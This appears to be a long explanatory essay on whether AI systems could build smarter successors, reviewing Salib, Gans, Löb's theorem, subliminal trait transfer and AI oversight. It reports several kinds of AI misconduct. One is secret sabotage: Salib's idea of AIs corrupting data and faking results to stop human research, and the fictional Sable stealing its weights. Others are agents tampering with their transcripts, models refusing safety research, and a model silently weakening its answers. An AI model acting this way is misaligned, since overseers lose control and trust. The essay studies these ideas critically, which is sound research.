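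In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky wrote that Chollet's argument seems to assume that no single system can get much further on a problem than all of civilisation has. That is false for Go, where AlphaGo Zero passed the accumulated knowledge of human players in three days. Yudkowsky asked what makes designing AI different.

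Go has a perfect test of success that takes almost no effort to run. AlphaGo Zero also didn't design a better AI; it got better at Go through training that people at DeepMind designed. But the example still undermines Chollet's claim, because the designers could not play nearly as well as the system they built. They needed a training procedure and a way to recognise a win. Similarly, a developer training a better AI needs a test that better systems pass more often, but doesn't need a designer smarter than the result. The available tests of general ability are much less reliable than the rules of Go. This is a real obstacle, but it is different from the one Chollet described.

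Chollet's evidence is also about single brains working alone. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with him that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history. But Barak pointed out that a simulated population of average people would still speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. A company running many copies of a model is much closer to that simulated population than to a single brain working alone.

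### Scarce data and slow feedback

Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of new internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress past 2028. Developers can pay experts to write demonstrations, but people may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a model that is better than they are. This is one reason developers are turning to synthetic data.

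Outside mathematics and programming, how far models can learn from their own checked attempts depends on how quickly and cheaply those attempts can be checked. A program can fail its tests in seconds. Checking an attempt in biology may require a laboratory experiment, which is slower, more expensive and less conclusive. With the transport system, a developer that waited for real outcomes would get each data point ten years after the attempt.

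AI research is one of the easier cases. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that AI agents can test a change to a training method, observe the result and keep whatever speeds up their own progress. An AI could therefore improve quickly at building AI while improving slowly at medicine. That would be enough to sustain recursive self-improvement, at least as long as results from small experiments carry over to full training runs.

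### Weak supervisors

For tasks without an automatic check, someone has to judge the answers, and the judge may be less capable than the model. Burns and colleagues studied this problem by using a weak model in place of the human judge. They trained a strong model on labels (answers to training examples) produced by the weaker one, a method called weak-to-strong supervision. When the strong model ends up better than its supervisor, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

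They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If a supervisor scores 60% on a task, and a strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about that much when a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019) supervised GPT-4 on language tasks. They recovered nearly 80% of the gap with a method that encourages the strong model to be confident in its own predictions. Results were poor at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the closest of their tasks to real supervision.

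The weak labels only have to show the strong model which task to do, and it then applies knowledge it already has. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of language models saved at different points during pretraining and found that the strong model beat its supervisor only after enough pretraining. In their mathematical model, the strong model improves at first and then stalls at a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

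Other work since 2023 has found further limits. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in image recognition, the share of the gap recovered falls steadily as the supervisor lags further behind. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more labels eventually wiped out the gain. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that a weak supervisor's errors can grow severe on unfamiliar kinds of data, and proposes learning when to trust its labels. Better methods may still close much of the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that a team of Claude agents recovered 97% of it on one dataset, where two human researchers had managed 23%. But they saw no significant gain when they tried one of the agents' methods at production scale.

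Weak supervision can therefore direct a successor's abilities, but pretraining or practice has to produce most of them first. A developer also couldn't calculate the share recovered on tasks beyond human ability, because the formula requires correct labels that nobody would have. Burns and colleagues add that their results may be too optimistic. Their strong models were pretrained on plenty of human-level work, so the data already contained examples of the ability they were drawing out, but it would not contain examples of superhuman ability.

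## Would an AI choose to build something smarter than itself?

An AI that knew how to train a more capable successor would still need a reason to do it. The standard claim is that almost any goal would give it one, because a more capable AI could cure more diseases or make more paperclips. Researchers call self-improvement an instrumentally convergent subgoal, meaning that it would be useful to agents with very different final goals. Other common examples are staying switched on and acquiring resources. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the claim in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

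It is easy to accept that an AI would choose to build something smarter than itself if its goals stay the same while its abilities grow. But a newly trained successor may have different goals, and it would then use its greater abilities to pursue those. Chalmers allowed for this when he listed an AI's own reluctance among the things that could stop an intelligence explosion.

### A successor as a rival

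In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. People fear highly capable AI because it could have any goal, and because nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goal they intend. Both reasons also apply when the builder is an AI. Salib uses words like "fear" and "want" as shorthand, and his argument requires only that an AI act as if it had fears and wants.

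Salib begins with a paperclip-making AI that builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts taking apart the hardware that the paperclip maker runs on, and destroys its creator when the creator tries to disable it. Giving the successor the same goal would not prevent this conflict if the goal credits each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself. An AI seems better able than people to pass on its goal, because it could copy its objective function, the code that scored it during training, while people cannot write down everything they value. But a copy of this function would make the successor a more capable competitor for the same metal. Salib expects most AIs to have goals tied to their own output in this way, since an AI would learn little from being rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip.

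The builder could instead give both AIs the same shared score. Salib thinks this would fail too, because of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns to pursue something that went along with high scores during training. Suppose the first AI earned its paperclip scores by bending metal and came to value bending. Its successor, trained on the same score, finds that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The shared score rises, but by the first AI's values, its more capable successor is wasting metal.

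Researchers have seen this happen in simple systems. In an experiment Salib describes, they rewarded an AI for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and there were always more chests than keys. They then moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

To avoid the problem, the builder would have to copy its actual goals rather than the score that produced them. Those goals are spread across billions of weights, which neither people nor current AIs can read well enough to do this. Salib concludes that aligning a successor would be about as hard for an AI as aligning an AI is for people.

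### Which ability comes first

An AI has a reason not to improve itself only if it can see that doing so is dangerous and cannot yet remove the danger. Salib therefore considers three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved AI with its present goals. The table gives his account of the six orders in which these abilities could arrive. He rates how dangerous each order would be for people, then rates it again after asking what the world would have to be like for that order to be likely.

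| Order of arrival | What the AI does | First rating | Rating if this order were likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High | Low |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low | Low |
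| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

The second ratings are lower because most of the dangerous orders require alignment to be easy. If aligning an AI were easier than improving one, people would probably solve alignment soon, since they can already improve AI. If alignment arrived before anyone could see the risk, it would have to happen more or less by itself. That would be dangerous if AIs automatically took on the goals of whoever built them, but Salib cannot think of a mechanism that would cause this.

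He considers the third order by far the most likely, because he expects easier abilities to come first. To see the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it needs the same awareness and the ability to advance the state of the art in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is both capable and aligned. Human abilities fit this ranking, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

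So far, AI models have been able to explain why one AI might threaten another before they could do AI research as well as humans. Salib reports that GPT-4 could readily give such an explanation. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1, a much more capable model, was still much worse at AI research than the company's human researchers.

The ranking has a weak point, though, because an AI agent can improve a training method by trial and error without considering what goals the resulting model will have. Salib mentions AIs that improve other AIs without any awareness of their own goals. He calls them a serious danger but sets them aside as tools that people would use. An AI can also understand a risk without acting on that understanding. For example, a model that explains the danger correctly when asked may never consider it during a coding task.

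A smaller problem is that Salib at first rates one of the last three orders low and the other two high, for no clear reason. In all three, the AI can align a successor before it can build one, so it would build one as soon as it could.

Salib predicts from the third order that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". This differs from the usual story of takeoff. Such an AI would see the danger and decline to improve further until it had solved alignment. People would be about as capable as the AI, so they would have a real chance of solving alignment first. Salib warns that people could waste this chance by pushing AI past human level themselves, or by letting millions of human-level AIs work together freely.

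AI developers have kept releasing more capable models since 2024, but this does not refute the prediction, because people, not AIs, decided to build those models.

### Holding back together

People sometimes build things they know are dangerous. American AI companies keep going partly because they expect Chinese competitors to continue if they stop. AIs could be in the same kind of race, but Salib thinks they would have better ways out of it. They might reveal their code to one another to check each other's plans. An AI facing an exact copy of itself could partly infer the copy's plans from its own. There may also be very few AIs able to improve themselves at first, and if there were only one, it would not need to coordinate with any others.

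People would still make new AIs. Salib suggests that a few capable AIs might also prevent this by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code, damaging their hardware or producing false results. These AIs would have a motive that people lack, because developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

Salib presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from superintelligence. It would also mean that AIs were secretly overruling people about what to build, and AIs that could do that would already be dangerous. The incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated over a makeshift message board makes unauthorised cooperation between AIs more plausible. But those agents cooperated to do more than they were allowed to, whereas Salib's AIs would have to cooperate to do less than they were asked to.

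### Gans's paperclip economy

The economist Joshua Gans had earlier used a formal model to reach a narrower conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In the model, anyone can seize everything that weaker agents own. People differ in strength, and an AI whose only goal is paperclips starts with none but can spend resources to become stronger. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses up, the AI continues until it is stronger than everyone and owns everything.

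Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful requires an AI that specialises in accumulating power. This changes the paperclip maker's choice, because a power-seeking AI would soon be stronger than the paperclip maker and would spend all the resources it could take, including the paperclip maker's, on gaining more power. If the paperclip maker has enough metal for a thousand clips, it can make them all if it leaves the power-seeker off, but none if it switches it on. It therefore leaves the power-seeker off and has to get any more resources through voluntary trade.

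This does not stop the AI from building something smarter than itself. In the model, the paperclip maker switches on research AIs, such as one that works out how to turn wood into material for clips. A research AI has no power of its own, so its maker can withhold resources from it. The result therefore depends on keeping research and power apart, which would be difficult in practice. An AI very good at finding flaws in software would be useful both for research and for seizing other people's computers.

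Gans considers whether the paperclip maker could order the power-seeker to collect resources, hand them over and stop. He thinks this would fail, because the power-seeker could never be certain that it had finished and might not be able to restart after switching itself off. It would therefore keep running and accumulating power.

Gans says his paper cannot settle whether an AI could improve itself directly while keeping its original goals. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a plain-language version of his argument on VoxEU, he accepts that the catastrophe could still happen if AIs can improve without rewriting themselves or can solve the control problem with complete confidence. Salib calls the assumptions of Gans's model highly debatable and tries to do without them. His argument covers more kinds of self-improvement, but it works only if alignment remains unsolved for a while after AIs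 learn to improve themselves.

### Ways around the danger

Critics of Salib's argument have pointed out that some goals may be much easier to pass on than others. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has less to check in a successor than one whose goal is to protect human welfare in all its detail. The AIs with humane goals might then hesitate while the paperclip makers went ahead. Salib's account of goal misgeneralisation partly answers this objection, since a goal that is simple to describe may still be scattered unreadably through a network's weights. That answer would fail if an AI learned to build systems whose goals were written out explicitly. But an AI that solved alignment this way would align its successors with its own goals, which need not be good for people.

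An AI could also become more effective without any new training. If it ran on ten times as many chips and its work could be split neatly among them, it could do a year's work in about five weeks. Salib concedes that better hardware is a relatively low-risk way to improve, but he argues that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. He adds that thinking much faster could change how the AI behaves. Copies of the AI might also compete with one another if each copy's goals were about itself.

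I find no great obstacle there for a careful AI, which could rent existing chips and delete each copy when its task was done.

More chips alone would not produce a successor, but the AI could use the extra speed to work on aligning one. Its pause near human level might then be much shorter than Salib expects.

Another objection is that a single AI could break a joint pause. Suppose 100 independently built AIs each have a 1% chance of not caring whether their successors share their goals. The chance that at least one doesn't care is about 63%. That figure would be wrong if most agents were copies of a few models, since the copies would tend to be cautious or careless together. Defenders of Salib can answer that any AI with lasting goals for the world would want its successor to pursue them. But an AI may have no such goals. When someone asks a present-day agent to make code run faster, it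 usually does the work without checking whether the code will help train its replacement.

Even an AI that cares about its goals might risk building a smarter successor, because its developer may replace it anyway. Suppose it expects to be replaced next year by a model with only a 5% chance of sharing its goals. If it thinks a successor it trains itself has a 30% chance of sharing them, building that successor is the better bet. Salib treats the threat of replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but an AI that could not obstruct it would have a reason to build its own successor first.

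### A pause that protects nobody

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of Salib's reasoning about the AI but reject his reassuring conclusion. SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells a story from their book about an AI called Sable, which steals its own weights from the company that made it and tries to improve itself. Sable finds that further training would change its goals, and it is not yet intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand without changing them, so it waits, much as Salib predicts.

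While it waits, Sable gathers money and influence, and sabotages rival developers by corrupting their training runs. It also makes specialised versions of itself, which the book describes as "lobotomized so as to follow orders" (quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). One of these versions designs a virus that kills a large part of humanity. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to write a more intelligent version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences. It then repeats the process.

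The story is fiction, and Yudkowsky and Soares present only its ending as a prediction. Still, it describes a plausible way for Salib to be right about the pause but wrong that it would bring safety. An AI could become able to do enormous harm before it could safely improve itself. The virus specialist also resembles one of Gans's research AIs, and its research gives Sable power over people.

Another difficulty is that Salib's examples involve AIs with one settled goal. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a mixture of strange drives that sometimes conflict, and to fix whatever it regards as flaws once it can change itself. Those flaws could include any humane goals its developers had managed to give it. Such an AI might not want to preserve its present goals exactly as they are, so the risk of those goals changing would be less likely to deter it from building a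 smarter AI.

### When the company gives the order

Salib is answering the classic argument, in which an AI acts rationally to achieve its own goals. His reply matters much less when a company assigns the work to AI, because the company can retrain or replace a model that openly refuses, though hidden sabotage would be a more serious obstacle.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested four models for both kinds of behaviour. Each model acted as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, while another AI played the users and simulated the output of software tools. The assistant had to help change, improve or monitor an AI model, which in some versions of the test was the assistant itself. Some tasks concerned safety, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, while others were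 ordinary research, such as improving a model's mathematics.

The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some attempts as suspicious, but every flagged case they checked by hand was a false alarm. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

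Some of the refusals resemble the reluctance Salib predicts, since the models often declined to contribute directly to their own training or deployment, or to do research that would reduce models' autonomy. But Souly and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to the purpose of the research, and some occurred because the AI playing the user sometimes turned a harmless task into an objectionable one, for instance by changing the goal from better mathematics to doing students' homework for them. The differences between models also suggest that reluctance depends on how a developer trains a model, rather than appearing automatically once a model is capable enough.

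The absence of sabotage is encouraging but limited evidence. A model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught, and these models sometimes suspected they were being tested. When allowed to reason first, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1%.

In its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. A developer that wanted such a model to build a successor would have to worry more about it cutting corners than about it refusing to start.

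In one prominent case in 2026, a model held back on AI research because of its developer's decision. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. The restriction covered work such as building pretraining pipelines and designing AI chips, according to a passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic was concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole, according to a passage in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. A user who got poor help with training a model could have mistaken the company's policy for the model's own reluctance.

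## Can a builder trust a successor it cannot fully predict?

Salib's cautious AI stops because it cannot be sure that a successor would share its goals. A company has the same uncertainty about the models it trains. Better forecasting can only partly remove it, because a builder that could predict everything a new system would do would already be as capable as that system. Yet people often trust things they can't predict. DeepMind's researchers could not have predicted AlphaGo Zero's moves, but after testing it they had good reason to expect it to win. A builder needs similarly good reason to be confident about what a successor will try to do.

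Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call reasoning about a smarter agent Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard such an agent is for people to predict. They compare a military drone with an artificial general. Programmers could verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but they cannot check the general's plans one by one, because running a war requires it to think of plans they never considered. An AI that builds a smarter AI is in the same position as those programmers. Soares and Fallenstein later wrote a separate paper on the problem. Its abstract, in MIRI's *New report* (2015), treats the first agent's reasoning about its later versions as one part of keeping an intelligence explosion aligned with human interests.

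### An agent that acts only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff stated the problem mathematically in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They studied agents that act only on proof. Few real systems work this way, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that engineers often use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. An AI about to build something smarter than itself might need at least that level of reliability.

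Suppose a parent agent reasons in a theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, and takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that also requires a safety proof in T before each action but is much better at finding proofs. Building the successor is an action, so the parent must first prove in T that building it is safe, without knowing which actions the successor will choose.

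The parent knows that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action is safe, it must also show that what T proves about safety is true. Let □φ mean that T proves φ. The parent then needs T to prove □φ → φ for every claim φ about the safety of an action. This requirement seems harmless, since the parent already relies on T for all its own decisions.

Löb's theorem rules it out. In words, a theory can prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true" only when it already proves φ. In symbols, with T ⊢ φ meaning that T proves φ:

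If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

If T proved that any proof of 1 = 2 in T would be correct, T would also prove that 1 = 2. It would then be inconsistent and prove everything, including that every action is safe. Once a consistent T has a proof about a particular action, it can also prove that this proof is reliable. But relying on this would require the parent to check every action beforehand, so the successor could do nothing that its parent had not already worked out.

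The philosopher Volker Halbach (2026) gives a short proof that no consistent theory T can establish its own soundness in general. Logicians can construct a sentence γ that is equivalent to "T does not prove γ". Suppose T proves that everything it proves is true. Then T proves that if it proves γ, then γ is true and T does not prove γ. So T proves that it does not prove γ. This is equivalent to γ, so T has proved γ. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T can also prove that it has proved γ, which contradicts its earlier result.

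### Two generations of successors

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A stronger theory, T₁, adds axioms to T₀ stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way.

An agent A₂, which reasons in T₂, considers building A₁, which reasons in T₁. A₁ will act only on proofs in T₁, and T₂ contains the axiom that everything provable in T₁ is true. A₂ can therefore prove that everything A₁ does will be safe, including building its own successor. A₁ then uses the same argument to build A₀, which reasons in T₀. The line ends with A₀, which cannot prove the safety of a successor that reasons in T₀ or anything stronger.

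Each successor uses up one layer of axioms, so a line of 49 successors, as in the example with 10% gains, would have to start with 49 layers. The weaker theories would barely limit the successors' ordinary work, since Peano arithmetic is enough for most engineering calculations. A₀ could be far faster than A₂ and far better at design, but it would lack the grounds that recursive self-improvement requires for building another successor.

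### Ways round the theorem

An agent could trust its successors without basing that trust on proofs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a problem with this, known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point but may leave the job to its successor. It trusts the successor to make sure the button gets pressed, so waiting seems safe. The successor reasons the same way about the next agent, and no agent ever presses the button. *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, works through one case where this kind of trust succeeds, but calls the reasons rather fragile.

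Another option is to change the logic. Löb's theorem assumes that an agent believes whatever the logic proves, believes the consequences of its beliefs, and, when it believes something, also believes that it does. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences, and it proposes two that don't. A logic that escapes the theorem has to restrict something the proof uses, so the agent loses some ordinary ability to reason about itself.

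The most natural way around the problem is to stop demanding certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein were less hopeful, because many of the same obstacles had reappeared in early probabilistic logics. Armstrong's point removed an objection to trust but gave no reason for it, and Demski and colleagues try to provide one.

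Demski and colleagues count one decision-maker as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it had the chance. Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, covering every situation it could meet. Any plan in which the agent rewrites itself leads to the same outward behaviour as some plan in which it does not. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the rewrite cannot be an improvement, so the agent has no reason to make it. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has settled everything in advance and never has to trust a decision it cannot foresee.

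Agents that decide one step at a time are more realistic, but they can fail to coordinate with themselves. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It receives $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self will choose red with probability p, its expected payoff is 5p dollars for red and 10(1 − p) dollars for green, so it picks red whenever p is above two-thirds. Such an agent would choose to rewrite itself to pick green both times. To show that an agent would not modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never fails to coordinate with itself in this way, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They also try narrower assumptions, and present all their results as sketches that are far from practical advice.

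None of this prevents anyone from building a successor. People rely on arithmetic without a proof inside arithmetic that it is sound, and they would probably rely on a well-tested AI too. The theorem limits the strongest kind of guarantee, and it matters most to an AI that refuses to proceed without that guarantee.

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it finds a proof that the change is useful. But even a valid proof would cover only the goal somebody had written down. According to a result derived in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), systems that improve themselves by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real objective, can get worse at the real objective even though their goals never change.

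### Traits that pass through training data

Frontier models are trained networks, and nobody knows how to state "this model is safe" as a theorem about billions of weights. Developers might instead hope that if a model that has behaved well for months writes much of its successor's training data, the successor will behave well too. Models do inherit traits this way, but unreliably, and sometimes through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

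In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs don't mention it, and they named this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

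In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model or closely matched ones. Their mathematical explanation is that two networks with the same starting weights respond to training in related ways. A small enough step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any data, cannot move the student further from the teacher as measured by the teacher's training objective. For a student with different starting weights, learning to imitate the teacher's numbers has no such link to the teacher's preference for cats.

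That condition matters a great deal for successors. A new pretraining run, such as the one for GPT-6 Astra, normally starts from new random weights, so number lists from an older model would probably do little to pass on its traits. But developers also make several versions from one base, and traits could pass between those.

Choosing the right data can also get around the condition. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues to select from ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each pair, the method measures how much more a teacher favors the preferred answer when given a secret instruction, then keeps the pairs with the largest increases. Training on those pairs strengthened the trait described in the instruction, including in four models unrelated to the teacher. A developer that lets an AI select training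 data therefore has to worry about which examples it picks as well as what they contain.

It is unclear how much of this happens in real training. Nief and colleagues found the number-list effect when they used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student model normally mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time when asked about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time, but only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works.

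More serious traits can pass too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students acquired a better ability to count letters, a tendency to hack while working as agents, and a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). The results depended closely on the set-up. Inheritance can also be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a similar trait more strongly than the one its teacher has. That would be a problem for an AI trying to pass on its exact goals, and for a developer that tested only for the trait it knew about.

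### Ten generations

Most of these experiments involve one teacher and one student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of students. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number lists that the fine-tuned model produced. That copy produced the lists for the next fresh copy, and so on. They ran three of these chains and asked every model the same twenty questions about choosing an animal.

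The original model never mentioned owls in 300 attempts. The first teachers mentioned them in every answer, their students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. Most of the drop came at the first step. After that, each generation kept about 90% of its predecessor's rate on average.

Vo and colleagues also measured how the internal activity of the owl-loving teachers differed from that of the original model, and how far each student had shifted in the same direction. By the tenth generation, the students still had between 47% and 58% of the teachers' shift, depending on the layer of the network. When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the students stopped mentioning owls, but the shift was still there for every question. The researchers also added a tenth-generation student's own shift to the original model. At the greatest strength they tried, the original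 model mentioned owls in about 19% of answers on average across the three lines, even without the system prompt.

A developer that tested only the students' answers and used the wrong prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. But the internal measurement worked because the researchers had the original teachers and knew what to look for. The experiment also covers just one harmless trait in a small model. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lines because the teachers in those lines produced plenty of usable number lists.

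### Errors that compound and errors that checks catch

If each successor keeps 99% of what its makers wanted to preserve, about 90% remains after ten generations (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904) and about 61% after 49. If a check after every training run restores nine-tenths of the loss, each generation keeps 99.9%, and about 95% remains after 49 generations.

Whether a check catches gradual drift depends largely on what it compares each model with. A developer that accepts any model within 1% of its predecessor would accept all ten generations and end up almost 10% away from the original. If it compared each model with the original standard, it would reject the second generation. A company can keep such a standard in written requirements, old tests and the judgement of its staff. A line of AIs that corrected itself would restore its own standard, whatever that was. As *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as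 they get smarter?* puts it, an AI that doesn't care about human welfare "probably also doesn't care about caring about human welfare".

A constant 1% loss may also be optimistic. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood" until people lose control. If the loss began at 1% and grew by half each generation, only about 27% would remain after ten generations. Losses could grow this way if each model helped check the next and checked less well as its own aims drifted. These percentages are only illustrations, and an average can hide a small change that matters more than all the others.

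The training method affects whether traits grow or fade across generations of models. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona or a belief, then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. With ordinary fine-tuning, the trait mostly faded or stayed the same, and in the rare cases where it grew, the models usually became less coherent. With preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, the trait could grow reliably if the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own outputs. It stopped growing when they restarted from the original model each time. A developer could therefore limit this growth by restarting from a clean model, but would lose some of the time saved by improving an existing one.

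### Human and AI checkers

People are the obvious choice to uphold the original standard, but they work slowly and may get worse at checking. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as AI writes more code. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the expertise they need to find problems and the opportunity to look for them.

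AI checkers can keep up, and they catch mistakes that people miss. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes to its code. The company tested this reviewer on bugs that had got past its earlier checks and caused incidents on its claude.ai website, and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them. It would have missed the rest, even though nobody had tried to hide them. A misaligned model trying to "poison" its successor, in Chan, Winter and colleagues' phrase, might deliberately write code that looked innocent.

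An AI checker might also share the blind spots of the AI it checks, particularly if both are versions of the same model. It can even pass on its own traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge scored a student model's answers, and the student trained on those scores with the group-comparison method that DeepSeek used for R1. The student saw only its own answers and the scores, but it could still pick up the judge's hidden preference. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in scores between judges with and without the preference. They detected no transfer when they gave the same preference to a judge built on another model.

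Using a checker from a different family therefore seems sensible, but it isn't a complete safeguard. The transfer varied between traits and students even within one family, and models from different companies learn from much of the same internet text. A frontier developer may also have no outside model good enough to judge its best one.

Some checking may be unsuitable for AI, however capable it becomes. Soares and Fallenstein argue that people could hand a problem such as computer vision to a capable AI, because most AIs would benefit from seeing better, but could not safely give the problem of making AI correctable to a system with an incentive to deceive them. Weak-to-strong supervision might help a less capable but trusted checker get useful work from a stronger model, but someone would still have to establish that the stronger model was cooperating.

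### How far inspection tools can be relied on

A tool that could read a model's aims from its internal activity would remove much of this difficulty, because a checker would no longer have to infer those aims from behaviour. Behaviour can mislead even a careful checker, because models sometimes suspect they are being tested. Records can mislead too. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

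Researchers have made progress on finding traits they did not plant. Vo and colleagues' measurement needed the original teachers, but the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* searches for written instructions that would account for a set of training data. Given the selected preference pairs, it recovered instructions that reflected the hidden trait. A developer could run this search before training and throw out suspicious data. That would catch some inherited flaws, but not aims that a successor developed during its own reinforcement learning.

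Developers acknowledged in 2026 that they were far from having a dependable way to check their models. Anthropic wrote that it might be impossible to "build, integrate, and verify the tools" needed to tell whether misalignment was shrinking or compounding from one model to the next. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved challenge and say that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

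Anthropic expects that if AI systems start building their own successors, people will put most of their effort into overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" that the AI systems run. The lab's staff could test each model against a fixed standard and retrain any that failed. Without better inspection tools, they would have much more trouble with a model that passed every test for the wrong reasons.

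## How AI research labour feeds back into AI progress

A developer that uses AI systems as researchers gains a larger workforce with each better model, but the research also gets harder, as in Thorstad's fishing pond analogy. Economists study the balance between these two effects with an equation they first used for ordinary industries.

### The growth equation

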